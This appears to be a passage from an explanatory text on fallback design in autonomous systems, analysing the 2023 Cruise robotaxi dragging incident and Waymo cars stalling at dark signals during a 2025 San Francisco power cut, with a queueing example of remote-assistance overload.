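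A pull-up can also steer the aircraft into another aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore developed a companion system that chooses among nine maneuvers to avoid mid-air collisions, and engineers have since combined the two systems. A selector with more than one fallback can switch at the right moment but still choose the wrong fallback.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the events in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

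| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at about 19 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel rotations triggers an immediate stop |
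| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The first impact may have been unavoidable. Exponent calculated that to avoid the woman, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car detected the collision and correctly started its post-collision procedure. The procedure called for an emergency stop after a severe collision and, after a less severe one, a stop in the outermost lane to get the car out of traffic. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side.

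The software's failure to keep recognizing the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a person. Just before the impact, her body was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, and they could detect only a raised leg bent toward the next lane. The software then made the critical error of placing her beside the car instead of in front of it. It classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

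The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this choice did not require it to move. But its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. If the software had had either the correct impact location or a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

About four seconds after the car started moving again, another fallback stopped it. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but never identified them as a person's.

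A car that stays put unnecessarily blocks a lane and may be hit from behind, whereas one that moves with a person underneath can kill them. As with a misuse fallback, harms this unequal justify many false alarms. The car should therefore need strong evidence before moving, but the collision has just made its sensor data less reliable. Cruise redacted many details of how its software ranked collisions, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed these risks.

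The dragging would not have happened under a simpler rule that the car must stay stopped after hitting anything other than a vehicle until a person has checked. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. But we can't conclude from one accident that this rule is safer overall, because the report does not cover cases where pulling over prevented a second crash.

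Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the company's explanation that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still.

The case is also weak evidence of how often this happens. Cruise called it the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. One event in five million miles is consistent with a true rate from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. The rate of this particular mistake is even less certain, since it can occur only after a collision.

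Investigators depended on recordings that Cruise controlled. Hours after the accident, before Cruise's press team knew about the dragging, staff drafted a statement saying the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The video that Cruise showed journalists ended before its car reached her. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video the day after the accident but had not pointed out the dragging. It also found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the accident, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

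The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. An analysis by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) relies on the same published reports. The account is more credible because it gives second-by-second detail and includes facts that embarrassed the company, but no outside party has reconstructed the accident from independent data.

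### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask for remote confirmation before it proceeds. The car usually relies on its own judgment, and its fallback is to wait for an answer.

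Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo did not say how many cars stopped or how long they waited.

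An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and one of five staff members takes 30 seconds to answer each request. Those 100 requests an hour would be less than full-time work for one person. If the requests are independent, fewer than one in 500 has to wait.

Now suppose that a power cut raises the request rate twelvefold, to 1.2 an hour for each moving car. With every car moving, the fleet would send 1,200 requests an hour, but the staff can answer only 600. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once about 500 cars, half the fleet, are standing still, each for about 50 minutes.

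The problem comes from treating events with a common cause as independent, as with programs that fail on the same difficult inputs. Asking for help may be sensible for each car on its own, and testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem. Smaller failures might not reveal it either. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and reports that they worked well in smaller outages.

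Stopped cars can also obstruct each other. Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the street may then require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It also announced several longer-term changes:

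- A software update gives every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark intersections more decisively.
- Waymo is revising its confirmation procedure to suit the present size of the fleet.
- It is updating its emergency plans and its training for police, firefighters and other first responders.

The first two changes should reduce the number of requests during a power cut, but they also make the cars decide on their own more often at dark intersections. The effect on safety depends on how often remote answers prevented mistakes. If nearly every answer told the car to go ahead, the change reduces safety very little. Waymo has not published that figure, so the case does not show whether the cars would have done better without ever requesting help.

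The changes are also specific to power cuts. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks as well as the power supply. Cars might then need help more often but be unable to contact anyone, so they would need a fallback that works without a connection.
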